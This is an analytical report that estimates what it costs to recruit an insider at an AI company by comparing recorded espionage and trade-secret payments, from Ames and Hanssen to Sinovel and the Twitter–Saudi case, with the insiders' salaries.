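# What it costs to recruit an insider at an AI company, compared with what its staff earn

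## What it means to buy an insider, and how the price can be measured

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. Governments have long recruited insiders in one another's ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and companies and criminal groups recruit them in private firms. Some insiders sell what they know, while others act out of conviction, resentment or fear. Some make the first approach themselves. Courts, official inquiries and reporters have put figures on many of these arrangements, so there is a patchy public record of what buyers have paid.

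The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold secrets that states, rivals and criminals want. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of AI models and intellectual property. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked twenty specialists how feasible it would be to steal an AI company's methods in different ways. The specialists rated stealing them through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest.

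AI companies pay some of their staff far more than any government pays its officials. Whether these people also cost more to buy depends on what the buyer gets and on what "price" means, since people use the word for at least three different sums.

### Who is inside, and what they can reach

Sources define "insider" differently. Until May 2023 NPSA, Britain's National Protective Security Authority, used the word only for people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. It now applies the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, partly because careless staff do harm too. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the term just as broadly. It includes contractors, vendors, custodians, repair staff and people who know a product's secrets or the company's plans. *I'm Sorry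 Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps the older sense of an insider as someone who betrays trust.

The access definition works better for questions of price. A buyer has to choose from everyone who has access, most of whom would presumably refuse, and a definition that counts only those who betray their employer leaves the refusals out. From here on, an insider is therefore anyone with authorised access, whether an employee, a contractor or a supplier's staff. The British and American definitions also cover people whose access has ended. A researcher who has left still remembers how the old team trained its models, but a rival can often hire that person openly and pay a salary rather than a bribe.

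Insiders can hand over very different things, the most complete being a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights matter so much because they condense the computing, data and research that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Instead of repeating that training, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the stolen copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, its structure before training, which the weights themselves may reveal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards.

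Weights can be hard to steal, though. The files run to terabytes, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read them in full, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Few insiders at such a company can deliver the weights, even if they are willing. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against insiders, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public security commitments.

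Training methods are almost the opposite of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and find them scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that a researcher could let slip at a party. Many people need them to do their jobs, including engineers and IT staff who had no part in inventing them, so more insiders could usually sell a method than could sell the weights.

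The value of a stolen method depends heavily on who buys it. Unlike stolen weights, which give the buyer a working model at once, a method lets the buyer build better models repeatedly, but only if they already have the computing, data and engineers to use it. A buyer without these can still resell it. The value also depends on timing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is why rivals want them and also why they lose value. Some insights keep their edge for years, while rivals rediscover others within weeks, so a price that was reasonable in March may be far too high by June.

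An insider can also pass on what people say in meetings. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an encrypted audio recorder that staff had found in an executive conference room. Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder* reports that people discussed confidential research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with government in that room. The charge is unproven and the engineer is presumed innocent, but the case shows that prosecutors consider conversations worth stealing.

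People who work at an AI company do not learn all of its inside information, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times story, reports that in 2025 OpenAI limited staff to the projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice known as "information tenting". A buyer who wants a particular secret therefore has to recruit someone with access to it, and money spent on anyone else is mostly wasted.

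### Payment, reservation price and cost

Newspapers print the recorded payment, which is the amount an insider received, was promised or was offered, according to a court, an inquiry or a press report. It is the only relevant sum that outsiders regularly see.

Economists would instead ask about the reservation price, the smallest payment at which a given person would agree to betray an employer. Nobody observes it directly, and the person may not know it either. In the simplest account, it rises with what the insider stands to lose and with the chance of getting caught, but feelings also affect it. Someone who wants the buyer to succeed may have a reservation price of zero, while other people would not agree for any sum. Debts, a divorce or a lost promotion can lower a person's reservation price within a year, without any change in salary.

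A completed deal gives only an upper limit on the reservation price. If an engineer accepts $200,000, their reservation price that day was at most $200,000, and it might have been $20,000. A refusal would mean that it was higher, or that the engineer suspected a trap. Acceptances that end in court leave a public trace, but most refusals probably leave none, so the record consists almost entirely of upper limits.

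The buyer's total cost is larger than the payment. It includes the handlers, the officers who manage the insider, and the months or years that they spend on one person. It includes the approaches that failed. It also includes the risk of exposure, which for a state may mean expelled officers and a diplomatic quarrel, and for a company or a gang may mean prosecution. For anyone who sells freely and expects the buyer to pay, the three sums line up like this:

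reservation price ≤ agreed payment ≤ buyer's total cost

Coercion breaks the first link, because a frightened person may act for nothing although no free offer would have moved them.

How far total cost exceeds payment depends on the buyer. RAND observes that states reuse standing capabilities many times, so one more operation costs them much less than its full cost, which includes building the capability. RAND makes the point about attacks in general, but it fits recruitment well because an intelligence service already employs handlers, whereas a small rival firm that tries this once has to bear the whole cost of learning how. *AI Security Priorities* puts the commercial value of model weights at potentially billions of dollars. For something worth that much, a buyer with serious money would hardly notice the difference between paying $50,000 and $5 million, and the handlers, the delay and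 the danger of discovery may matter more to the decision.

Comparing any of these sums with average pay can also mislead, because a buyer needs only one person with the right access. If several people would do, the buyer is best off with whoever has the lowest reservation price. A few very well-paid researchers could therefore raise a company's average pay a good deal without raising the price a buyer faces. The lowest reservation price is likely to be lower among a thousand people than among ten, which is one reason to take seriously RAND's advice, repeated in *AI Security Priorities*, that AI companies should cut the number of people authorised to reach sensitive systems.

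Money is only one of the reasons people betray an employer. The usual summary is MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, cautiously trace it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. By ego Levchenko seems to have meant a taste for challenge and adventure; later writers extended it to cover resentment and self-importance. Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed convicted spies, and Irvin, a former CIA officer, think the scheme is too coarse to predict who will spy. They argue that it rests on common sense rather than research, and that it tempts people to reduce a complicated life to one word, such as "greedy". It remains useful as a checklist. Money is the only one of the four motives that a recorded payment measures at all directly, so a small payment may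 mean that the insider was cheap to recruit, or that he or she was hardly acting for money.

### Why the recorded payments mislead

The record contains only the insiders who got caught. Charney and Irvin note that psychologists can study only known spies they can reach, which in practice means prisoners who agree to talk. The US Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center searched public sources for every American espionage case since the Second World War and had found 120 by 1992. Hundreds of thousands of people with security clearances never spied, and an unknown number spied undetected.

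That unknown number could be large. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, though they meant state operations of every kind, not only recruited insiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI companies, says that at least two leading developers have lost research secrets to theft and that many similar cases probably remain unknown. It is hard to say which way the missing cases skew the figures. Large payments leave traces, such as bank deposits and new cars, so the record may overstate what insiders usually get. But an intelligence service that pays well may also protect its insiders well enough that none are caught, in which case the best-paid insiders would be missing from the record.

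Accounts of a case can confuse money promised with money received. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, and a jury has since convicted him. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), reported from the indictment that a Chinese company had offered him a post as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. SFist, in *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), citing the New York Times, said he was paid that amount for about a year and a half, which would come to some $266,000 before bonus and stock. The Los Angeles Times account supports only the offer. Even if he did collect the money, it was the salary for a job, and nobody can say how much of it was payment for documents.

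A volunteer's payment is a poor guide to what it would have cost to recruit a colleague who had never thought of selling. Volunteers are insiders who approach the buyer, as Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, the two best-known American spies for Moscow, both did. Volunteers usually name the terms, and their demands reflect the size of a debt or a private guess at what the secrets are worth, which no rival bidder corrects. The buyer also saves the cost of searching for a recruit.

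Payments also stretch over years, and the first payment has to overcome whatever held the person back. After that, leaving is dangerous. American researchers interviewed thirty imprisoned spies for a government study called Project Slammer and found that, as the early excitement faded and the stress grew, they were reluctant to stop because the risk of punishment was too high. The buyer can therefore pay less to keep an insider than to recruit the same person afresh, so the total paid over ten years is a poor estimate of the price of recruitment.

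### Shares, salaries and a common scale

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, which means company shares or rights to receive or buy them. Few government spies were ever paid this way. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, over a period that is often four years, so someone who loses the job early forfeits any shares that have not yet vested. In an employee share sale, a company that is not listed on a stock exchange lets its staff sell some of their vested shares for cash, to investors or back to the company.

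Where the record allows, the sections that follow give each payment in the money of its day and in 2026 dollars, with a note of whether the insider received it or was only promised or offered it. The 2026 figures are adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index, by which a dollar of 1985 is worth about three dollars now. If the record gives only a total and a span of years, the conversion uses the middle of the span and is approximate.

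The third form is the payment-to-pay ratio, the total recorded payment divided by the insider's lawful annual pay at the time. For example, if an official earning $40,000 a year in 1985 took $50,000 from a foreign service (about $150,000 in 2026 dollars), the ratio would be 1.25, or a year and a quarter's pay. For anyone with equity, lawful pay includes the shares that vested that year, at their value then. Leaving them out would make the ratio too high, perhaps several times too high for an AI researcher.

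The ratio of payment to annual pay makes it possible to compare a Cold War clerk with a software engineer, which dollar amounts alone do not. It has two weaknesses. First, it counts only one year's pay, while a person who gets caught loses much more. The forfeitable stake is the full financial loss from losing the job and being arrested, including future pay, unvested equity, legal costs and fines. Second, the ratio leaves out how long the payments took. An official on $40,000 a year who collects $400,000 has a ratio of 10 whether the money comes over eight years or in one afternoon, but over eight years it averages only 1.25 times the salary for each year of risk. Where the number of years is on record, this report gives it beside the ratio.

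## What governments have paid spies, set against their salaries

The public record of payments to insiders is probably fullest for government spies, because courts, inspectors general and congressional committees have all investigated the payments. The cases of Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who both sold American secrets to Moscow, are especially useful because investigators established what each man asked for and what he received.

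### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the CIA as a clerk, and from 1983 he headed the branch that checked the agency's Soviet sources for signs of betrayal. The job gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), put his pay at less than $70,000 a year. His last promotion was in 1982, so he probably earned rather less than that when he began selling secrets.

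Ames's first marriage was ending at the time. Under the settlement he owed his wife $300 a month for 42 months, or $12,600, and took over $33,350 of credit-card and other debts, a total of $45,950. The CIA's inspector general found that Ames thought the settlement might bankrupt him. After his arrest, Ames told Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, that he had owed perhaps $10,000 to $13,000 besides the money due to his wife, and that it was "not a truly desperate situation". But he had no house, and he wanted a family with the woman he was about to marry.

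In April 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, left a letter at the Soviet embassy in Washington for the KGB's most senior officer there. He described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, and he asked for $50,000. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled these men, so Ames thought he was selling the KGB something it already knew, and he planned to con it only once. A month later the KGB gave him $50,000 in cash, about $150,000 in 2026 dollars.

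That payment, at least 0.7 of a year's salary, is the closest thing to a recruitment price in Ames's case. He chose the figure himself, and it matches his debts much better than the value of anything he knew. It is weak evidence of what he would have wanted for real secrets, since he did not believe he was selling any.

Ames did his greatest damage less than four weeks later, on 13 June, when he gave the KGB documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources on Soviet affairs. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting. By Ames's account, nobody had prompted him or promised him more money. He later found his decision hard to explain. He said he had felt he could never step back over the line he had crossed and, underneath that, had been convinced there was "as much money as I could ever use". He also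 admitted that he was partly protecting himself, because some of these sources were well placed to tell the CIA about him.

The large payments came after that. Ames admitted that by 1 May 1989 the KGB had paid him over $1.8 million and had set aside another $900,000 for him. The committee reported that he appeared to have received about $2.5 million by the time of his arrest in February 1994. That total may already include some of the $900,000, so adding the two could count some of the money twice.

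On a salary of $70,000, $2.5 million is about 36 years' pay. Ames spied for nearly nine years, so he received about four times his salary for each year of spying. The KGB paid him two-thirds of the money before the halfway point. His payments averaged more than six times his salary over the first four years and only about twice his salary after that, if the totals for the first four years and the whole period are both right. This fits the argument that a buyer can keep an insider for less than it costs to recruit one, but Ames also changed posts while he was spying, and the KGB may have valued his later material less.

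He and his wife both pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit the proceeds to the US government. A judge sentenced him to life in prison and her to 63 months.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. He spied in three separate periods, and newspapers have often added together the money from all three. The most careful accounts are Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, which an FBI agent swore in 2001 to obtain Hanssen's arrest, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), which drew on long interviews with Hanssen.

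In 1979 Hanssen volunteered to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000 over about a year and a half, roughly $85,000 in 2026 dollars. He stopped when his wife found him reading a message from the Soviets. He said that he then gave money to charity in several $1,000 donations, on a priest's advice.

In October 1985 Robert Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB, offering documents he thought justified a $100,000 payment. The letter also named three KGB officers who were working for the United States, Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The KGB left him $50,000, and he thanked them without haggling. He wrote that he had little use for more than $100,000 because he could not "spend it, store it or invest it easily" without looking like a drug dealer. He suggested diamonds, some goodwill and eventually an escape plan.

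Pluta's affidavit records almost every cash delivery, so the payments can be added up. Hanssen collected $537,000 in cash from the KGB between November 1985 and December 1991. The KGB also gave him three diamonds, which it valued at $24,720, $17,748 and $11,700, and he returned the first and third for cash. Including the diamond he kept, he received about $555,000 over the six years, or around $1.5 million in 2026 dollars. This agrees with the inspector general's figure of at least $500,000 and three diamonds.

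His claim that he could not use more money is open to doubt. According to the inspector general, he hid up to $100,000 at once in a gym bag at home and put large amounts into a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He spent some of the money on cars, school fees and an addition to his house, and some on a Mercedes and jewels for a stripper. Even so, when the KGB left him $40,000 in September 1990, he told them it was "too generous".

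Besides paying Hanssen in cash, the KGB told him that it was putting money into a Moscow bank for him, which he never touched. In 1999 its successor, the SVR, told him that the account held about $800,000. Pluta lists three deposits, of $100,000 in 1987 and $50,000 in each of the next two years, and the KGB had said that the account earned 6 to 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, those deposits would have grown to around $430,000 by 1999, a little over half of what the SVR claimed. Moscow may have made other deposits that Pluta did not know about, or an officer may have exaggerated the total to encourage Hanssen.

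Hanssen told the SVR that money was not really put away for him "except in some vague accounting sense", and that the American side did the same. Prosecutors nevertheless cited the $800,000 as a reason he might flee in the *Hanssen detention proffer*, their argument for keeping him in jail before trial. A promise of this kind costs the buyer nothing until the spy gets out, and most spies who need to get out fail to do so.

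Many accounts of Hanssen's spying count money that Moscow promised him as money it paid him. RFE/RL (2001), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Moscow paid him $1.4 million in cash and diamonds. The Los Angeles Times, in *Diamonds Are a Spy's Best Friend*, wrote more precisely that he had been "paid or promised" that amount, and gave his FBI salary as $114,000. At that salary, which was his last, the roughly $605,000 he collected from 1985 onwards equals about five years' pay, while $1.4 million equals about twelve.

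Five years' pay is too low an estimate because Hanssen collected most of the money when he earned less. Until the end of 1991 he was in grade GS-14 of the federal pay scale, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15, and Ames was in the same grade. If the grade paid much the same at the FBI as at the CIA, Hanssen's salary was also under $70,000, and the $555,000 came to at least eight years' pay. Over six years of spying, that is about 1.3 times his salary each year.

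He broke off contact in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed. Though he was close to the top of the FBI's pay scale, by 1999 he was spending more than he earned and had credit-card debts, car loans, bank loans and school fees to pay. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s but told him in 1997 that she was running out of money. He told the inspector general's team that he aimed to get about $100,000 from the Russians, enough to tide him over until he retired. He collected $50,000 that August. The FBI found another $50,000 waiting for him in February 2001 and arrested him six days later, two months before his retirement date.

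Debt was never Hanssen's only motive. The inspector general's investigators thought that low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with spying and a belief that he would not be caught also played a part from the start. He had also just discovered that the FBI suspected an innocent CIA officer of his crimes, and he told the investigators that the case offered the excitement he craved. The sum he asked for in 1999 is still useful, because this is one of the few cases where the same person named a sum twice.

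### How rare large payments are

Ames and Hanssen are famous partly because they were paid so much. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) analyses 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, using the database of PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. It gives payments for 172 of them, grouped by when each person started spying.

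| Payment | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 41 | 34 | 94 |
| $50–$999 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 68 | 50 | 172 |

More than half of the spies received nothing. Of the 94 who were unpaid, the authorities stopped 46 before they could pass anything on, 24 acted for a cause or another country and did not ask for money, and the other 24 went unpaid for other reasons. Among the 78 who were paid, the typical amount was between $10,000 and $100,000, and more than a third received less than $10,000.

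Only 18 of the 172 received $100,000 or more. Four received at least $1 million, and Ames is the only one who started after 1979. The other three are John Walker, the army sergeant Clyde Conrad, and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who spied for China from inside the CIA. Hanssen started in 1979 and is not among the four, so Herbig evidently did not count the Moscow account.

Walker, a US Navy radioman, sold secrets for some twenty years before his arrest in 1985. Herbig puts him in the highest band, $1 million or more, without an exact total, so the ratio of his payments to his salary can only be given a lower limit. At Ames's salary, $1 million would have been more than 14 years' pay, and a radioman in the 1970s surely earned much less than Ames. Converted from the midpoint of his years of spying, $1 million is around $6 million in 2026 dollars. Spread over those years, though, it is only $50,000 a year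 in the money of the day, and the relatives and friends in his spy ring may have had a share.

Totals this large take time to build, and long spying careers have become rarer. Of those who started before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who started after 1990. This may help explain why nobody in the most recent group reached a million dollars, although inflation had made a million much easier to reach. The most recent group also includes more people who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws, and nobody would expect a foreign government to pay them. The fall in payments therefore does not prove that governments now offer less for the same secrets.

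The lower end includes many people who tried to sell secrets and failed. Herbig describes a wave of young enlisted volunteers in the 1980s who wanted to make some money and usually got caught first. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, an analysis of American cases up to 1998, found that 37 per cent of the military offenders failed at the first attempt and that investigators stopped another 19 per cent within a year. When the FBI arrests a soldier after one small payment, the sum in the database reflects how quickly he was caught, and nobody knows what the buyer would have gone on to pay.

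Fischer had payment figures for 115 cases. In 51 of them the spy received nothing, and in four the total reached $1 million or more. Fischer writes that only ten people received $100,000 or more, but her table shows twelve, including the four who reached $1 million. Herbig's later data support the table, since Herbig's 18 in 172 and the table's twelve in 115 are both just over 10 per cent. Herbig also counts 15 people at this level who began before 1990, so ten looks too few, unless several of them came to light only after Fischer wrote.

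Most of the people in both analyses were volunteers, so their payments are weak evidence of what recruitment costs. Herbig counts 120 volunteers and 87 recruits. Family or friends brought in 30 of the recruits, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, a little over a quarter of all 207 people.

### When the Americans were buying

American agencies were paying Soviet officers for secrets over the same years. In the letter that exposed Yuzhin, Motorin and Martynov to the KGB, Hanssen wrote that the Americans had given them substantial funds, and that one of the three used to travel home on leave with banknotes sewn into the base of a bag. He offered this as part of his evidence against them but gave no amounts.

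One American payment appears to have been far larger than anything Hanssen received. According to *Robert Hanssen*, an online encyclopedia article, the FBI paid a KGB agent $7 million for the file on an anonymous mole, whom it then identified as Hanssen from his fingerprints and voice. The inspector general dates the information that exposed him to late 2000, so the sum would be worth about $13 million now. The article is a weak source for such a large figure, so the claim is best treated as a report rather than an established fact.

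If the figure is right, the FBI paid more than eleven times as much to find Hanssen as the Russians had paid him since 1985. Hanssen needed small sums that he could hide while he kept working. Someone who sells one file and leaves does not have to hide anything from colleagues, so the buyer can pay the full price at once. The FBI also knew what it needed, because it had been searching for the mole for years and had spent much of that time investigating the wrong man.

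### Salary, seniority and the value of the secrets

The table below compares what Ames, Hanssen and Walker were paid for spying with their lawful pay. The 2026 values are approximate, and where a salary is marked "under", the ratio is a minimum.

| Case | Years | Payment | In 2026 dollars | Yearly pay | Ratio | Ratio per year of spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, first payment | 1985 | $50,000, received | $150,000 | under $70,000 | 0.7 or more | – |
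| Ames, total | 1985–94 | about $2.5 million, received | $6.6 million | under $70,000 | 36 or more | about 4 |
| Hanssen, KGB | 1985–91 | about $555,000, received | $1.5 million | probably under $70,000 | about 8 or more | about 1.3 |
| Hanssen, SVR | 1999–2001 | $50,000, received | $100,000 | $114,000 | 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Hanssen, Moscow account | 1987–2001 | $800,000, promised only | $1.6 million | $114,000 | 7 | – |
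| Walker | about 20 years, to 1985 | $1 million or more, received | $6 million or more | surely under $70,000 | 14 or more | 0.7 or more |

Salary explains very little of what spies were paid. In the late 1980s Ames and Hanssen were in the same pay grade and were both selling secrets to the KGB. Both had given it the names of Yuzhin, Motorin and Martynov, Ames four months before Hanssen. Yet Ames received more than four times as much as Hanssen. The KGB could not have based Hanssen's payments on his salary, because he refused to tell it who he was.

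Hanssen's price also did not rise with his salary. He asked for $100,000 in 1985 and aimed for about the same amount in 1999. His salary had risen considerably by then, while inflation had cut the value of that sum by about a third, from about $300,000 to about $200,000 in 2026 dollars. His price followed his debts and his idea of how much cash he could handle. This is only one case, and Hanssen was never a typical employee.

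The salaries in the table also cover a narrow range. Everyone in it lived on government pay, and nobody owned shares that he would have lost if arrested. The effect of a threefold difference in pay might not be visible in so few cases, and a difference of ten or twenty times might matter in ways that cannot be seen in these men's careers. They did have pensions to lose, but even that loss was partly negotiable. RFE/RL reported that Hanssen's guilty plea allowed his wife and children to receive his pension.

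Seniority did not bring more money either. Hanssen's cash payments from the KGB fell from $171,000 in 1989 to $115,000 in 1990 and $76,000 in 1991. In mid-1990 he moved to a more senior post, which FBI managers regarded as a step towards promotion. The job kept him travelling, and he warned the KGB that he would see less of what it wanted. Soviet money troubles may have contributed to the fall, but the KGB was paying for access, and his new post gave him less of it.

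The KGB's payments to Hanssen look more like a salary than a series of sales. He and the KGB usually exchanged packages on the same evening, so the KGB had probably counted out the cash before it saw what he had brought. In September 1989 he handed over papers on a secret American technical operation, which Pluta describes as a programme of enormous value and expense, and received $30,000, the same amount as the month before. The value of the secrets must still set some upper limit on what a government will pay, and Ames, who had exceptional access, received an exceptional amount.

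The KGB's payments to Hanssen were also small compared with the harm he did. The inspector general's investigators put the damage from his six years with the KGB at hundreds of millions of dollars, besides the deaths of at least three sources. Even if the damage was only $200 million, the KGB paid about three-tenths of a cent for every dollar of it, and could have paid him far more and still spent much less than the damage he caused.

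## What companies and criminals have paid employees for secrets or access

The people whom companies and criminals have tried to pay for secrets or access range from support agents earning a few hundred dollars a month to a consultant who probably earned more than a million dollars a year. The government spies all earned fairly similar salaries. These offers are less well documented than Cold War spying, because most of the figures come from prosecutions and lawsuits, and there are no figures when a company settles early or keeps quiet.

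Many thefts of company secrets also involve no recorded bribe. Mint reports that around 1,500 trade-secret cases reached US federal courts in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before, but in many of the thefts it describes, people took files to another company or started their own. When a buyer offers the insider a job, the salary also pays for their work, so the useful figure is the raise over their previous pay.

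### Rivals and states that wanted technology or information

The payment an insider receives can differ greatly from the sum promised, as in the case of Sinovel, a Beijing wind turbine maker. In 2011 Sinovel was the largest customer of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company now called AMSC, which supplied the software and electronics that controlled Sinovel's turbines. In the US Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, prosecutors said that Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy more than $700 million of further products and services. They alleged that Sinovel stole the software to avoid paying. Its insider was Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary.

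According to the indictment quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*, a Sinovel manager emailed Karabasevic a contract on 26 February 2011. It offered him 11 million renminbi (about $1.7 million at the time) to work for Sinovel from May 2011 to June 2017, "essentially doubling" his annual pay. That comes to about $275,000 a year, so he was probably earning a little under $140,000. The contract was worth about twelve years of his old pay, roughly six more than he would have earned by staying. According to the indictment, he copied the software's source code nine days after the email.

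In GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018), Daniel McGahn, AMSC's chief executive, said that Sinovel's executives were offering Karabasevic more than they earned themselves, and that nobody pays a consultant that much.

Karabasevic received very little of the money. A spokesman for the Austrian prosecutors told Recharge, an energy trade publication, that he admitted receiving around €15,000 ($20,500) between January and June 2011, which was less than two months' pay. The Austrian authorities arrested him in July, two months after the Sinovel contract was due to start, and a court convicted him in September. North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage* reports a sentence of twelve months in jail, two years of probation and €200,000 in damages, about thirteen times what he admitted receiving. Power Magazine reports three years in prison,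 which probably includes the probation.

He probably expected the contract as well as the €15,000, and might have refused the money alone. He was also angry with AMSC. His lawyer said he was unhappy about a change in his responsibilities, and messages shown at Sinovel's trial suggested that he wanted revenge. A contented colleague on the same salary might have demanded far more or refused any offer.

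AMSC valued the stolen software, which took fifteen programmers five years to write, at €7.5 million, or 500 times the cash Karabasevic received. The court found that AMSC lost more than $550 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel denied buying any secrets, but a jury convicted it in January 2018. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, little more than half of what it had owed before the theft.

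The theft also hurt AMSC's shareholders. GBH reports that the company's quarterly revenue fell from more than $100 million to $9 million, that its workforce shrank from nearly 1,000 to fewer than 300, and that the stock options it had used to attract staff became worthless. An insider with a large shareholding would have lost much of his wealth even if nobody had caught him, unless he had sold first.

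When a secret is legally for sale, the asking price limits what a buyer will pay an insider for it. DuPont, the American chemical company, had a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. The process could use low-grade ore, which gave DuPont an advantage over its rivals. Courthouse News reports that China's government tried to buy the technology in the early 1990s and that DuPont asked for $75 million, around $175 million in 2026 dollars. Chinese officials instead turned to Walter Liew, an American citizen who had designed a resin plant in China.

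In 1997 Liew contacted two retired DuPont employees, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler. He hired both as consultants, according to JD Supra's *Conviction for Economic Espionage*. Midpage's *United States v. Walter Liew* (2017), a summary of his appeal, lists payments to both men among the evidence and says investigators recovered DuPont documents from Liew and Maegerle. The trade secrets in the case included plant drawings and a document with the process's basic data.

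After a jury convicted Liew in 2014, the judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $27.8 million in profits from his Chinese contracts. That is more than a third of DuPont's asking price, and the buyers had other costs too. Stealing the process through former employees was therefore cheaper than licensing it, though not dramatically so, and most of the money seems to have gone to Liew, the middleman, rather than to the former staff.

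The ratio of payment to salary makes little sense for Maegerle and Spitler because they had no salary from DuPont when Liew approached them. They had no job or promotion at stake. Their fees could pass as ordinary consulting income, so they did not have to hide them as Hanssen did.

### What Saudi Arabia paid for Twitter users' details

Ahmad Abouammo received far more than Karabasevic for what looks like much less work. From November 2013 he managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States Joint Appendix* (2026), which reprints two lower-court rulings on his case, describes his dealings with Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. In December 2014 Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Twitter barred staff from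 accepting gifts worth more than $100.

In the following weeks Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account of @mujtahidd, an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family, including the email address and phone number behind it. Binasaker wired him $100,000 in February 2015. He sent another $100,000 in July, with an apology for the delay, although Abouammo had left Twitter in May, and a third $100,000 in early 2016. The trial judge found a good deal of circumstantial evidence that Abouammo had passed on users' details, but no direct evidence, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

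Abouammo's bribes total $242,000 or $342,000, depending on whether the third transfer counts as one. He was running a social media consultancy by then and told the FBI that Binasaker had paid him the $100,000 for legitimate services. The judge ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which matches the watch and two transfers. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* describes this sum as the watch and cash he had received as bribes.

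Prosecutor Eric Cheng told the jury in his closing argument that the bribes came to three times Abouammo's salary, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. If Cheng was counting only $242,000, the salary was about $80,000; if he was counting all the bribes, it was nearer $115,000. Either way, Abouammo received more than two years' salary for a few months' help. The ratio would be lower if his pay also included Twitter shares that vested during the year. His lawyers said he had been in financial trouble while at Twitter, according to The Western Journal's *Ex-Twitter Manager Sentenced to Prison for Spying and Money Laundering* (2022).

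Abouammo's case is not quite over. In December 2024 an appeal court upheld his convictions but threw out his 42-month sentence and ordered a new one. The Supreme Court then overturned his conviction for giving the FBI a false document (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The court ruled that prosecutors should not have charged the alleged offence in California because it took place at his home in Seattle (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). That decision does not affect the evidence about the payments.

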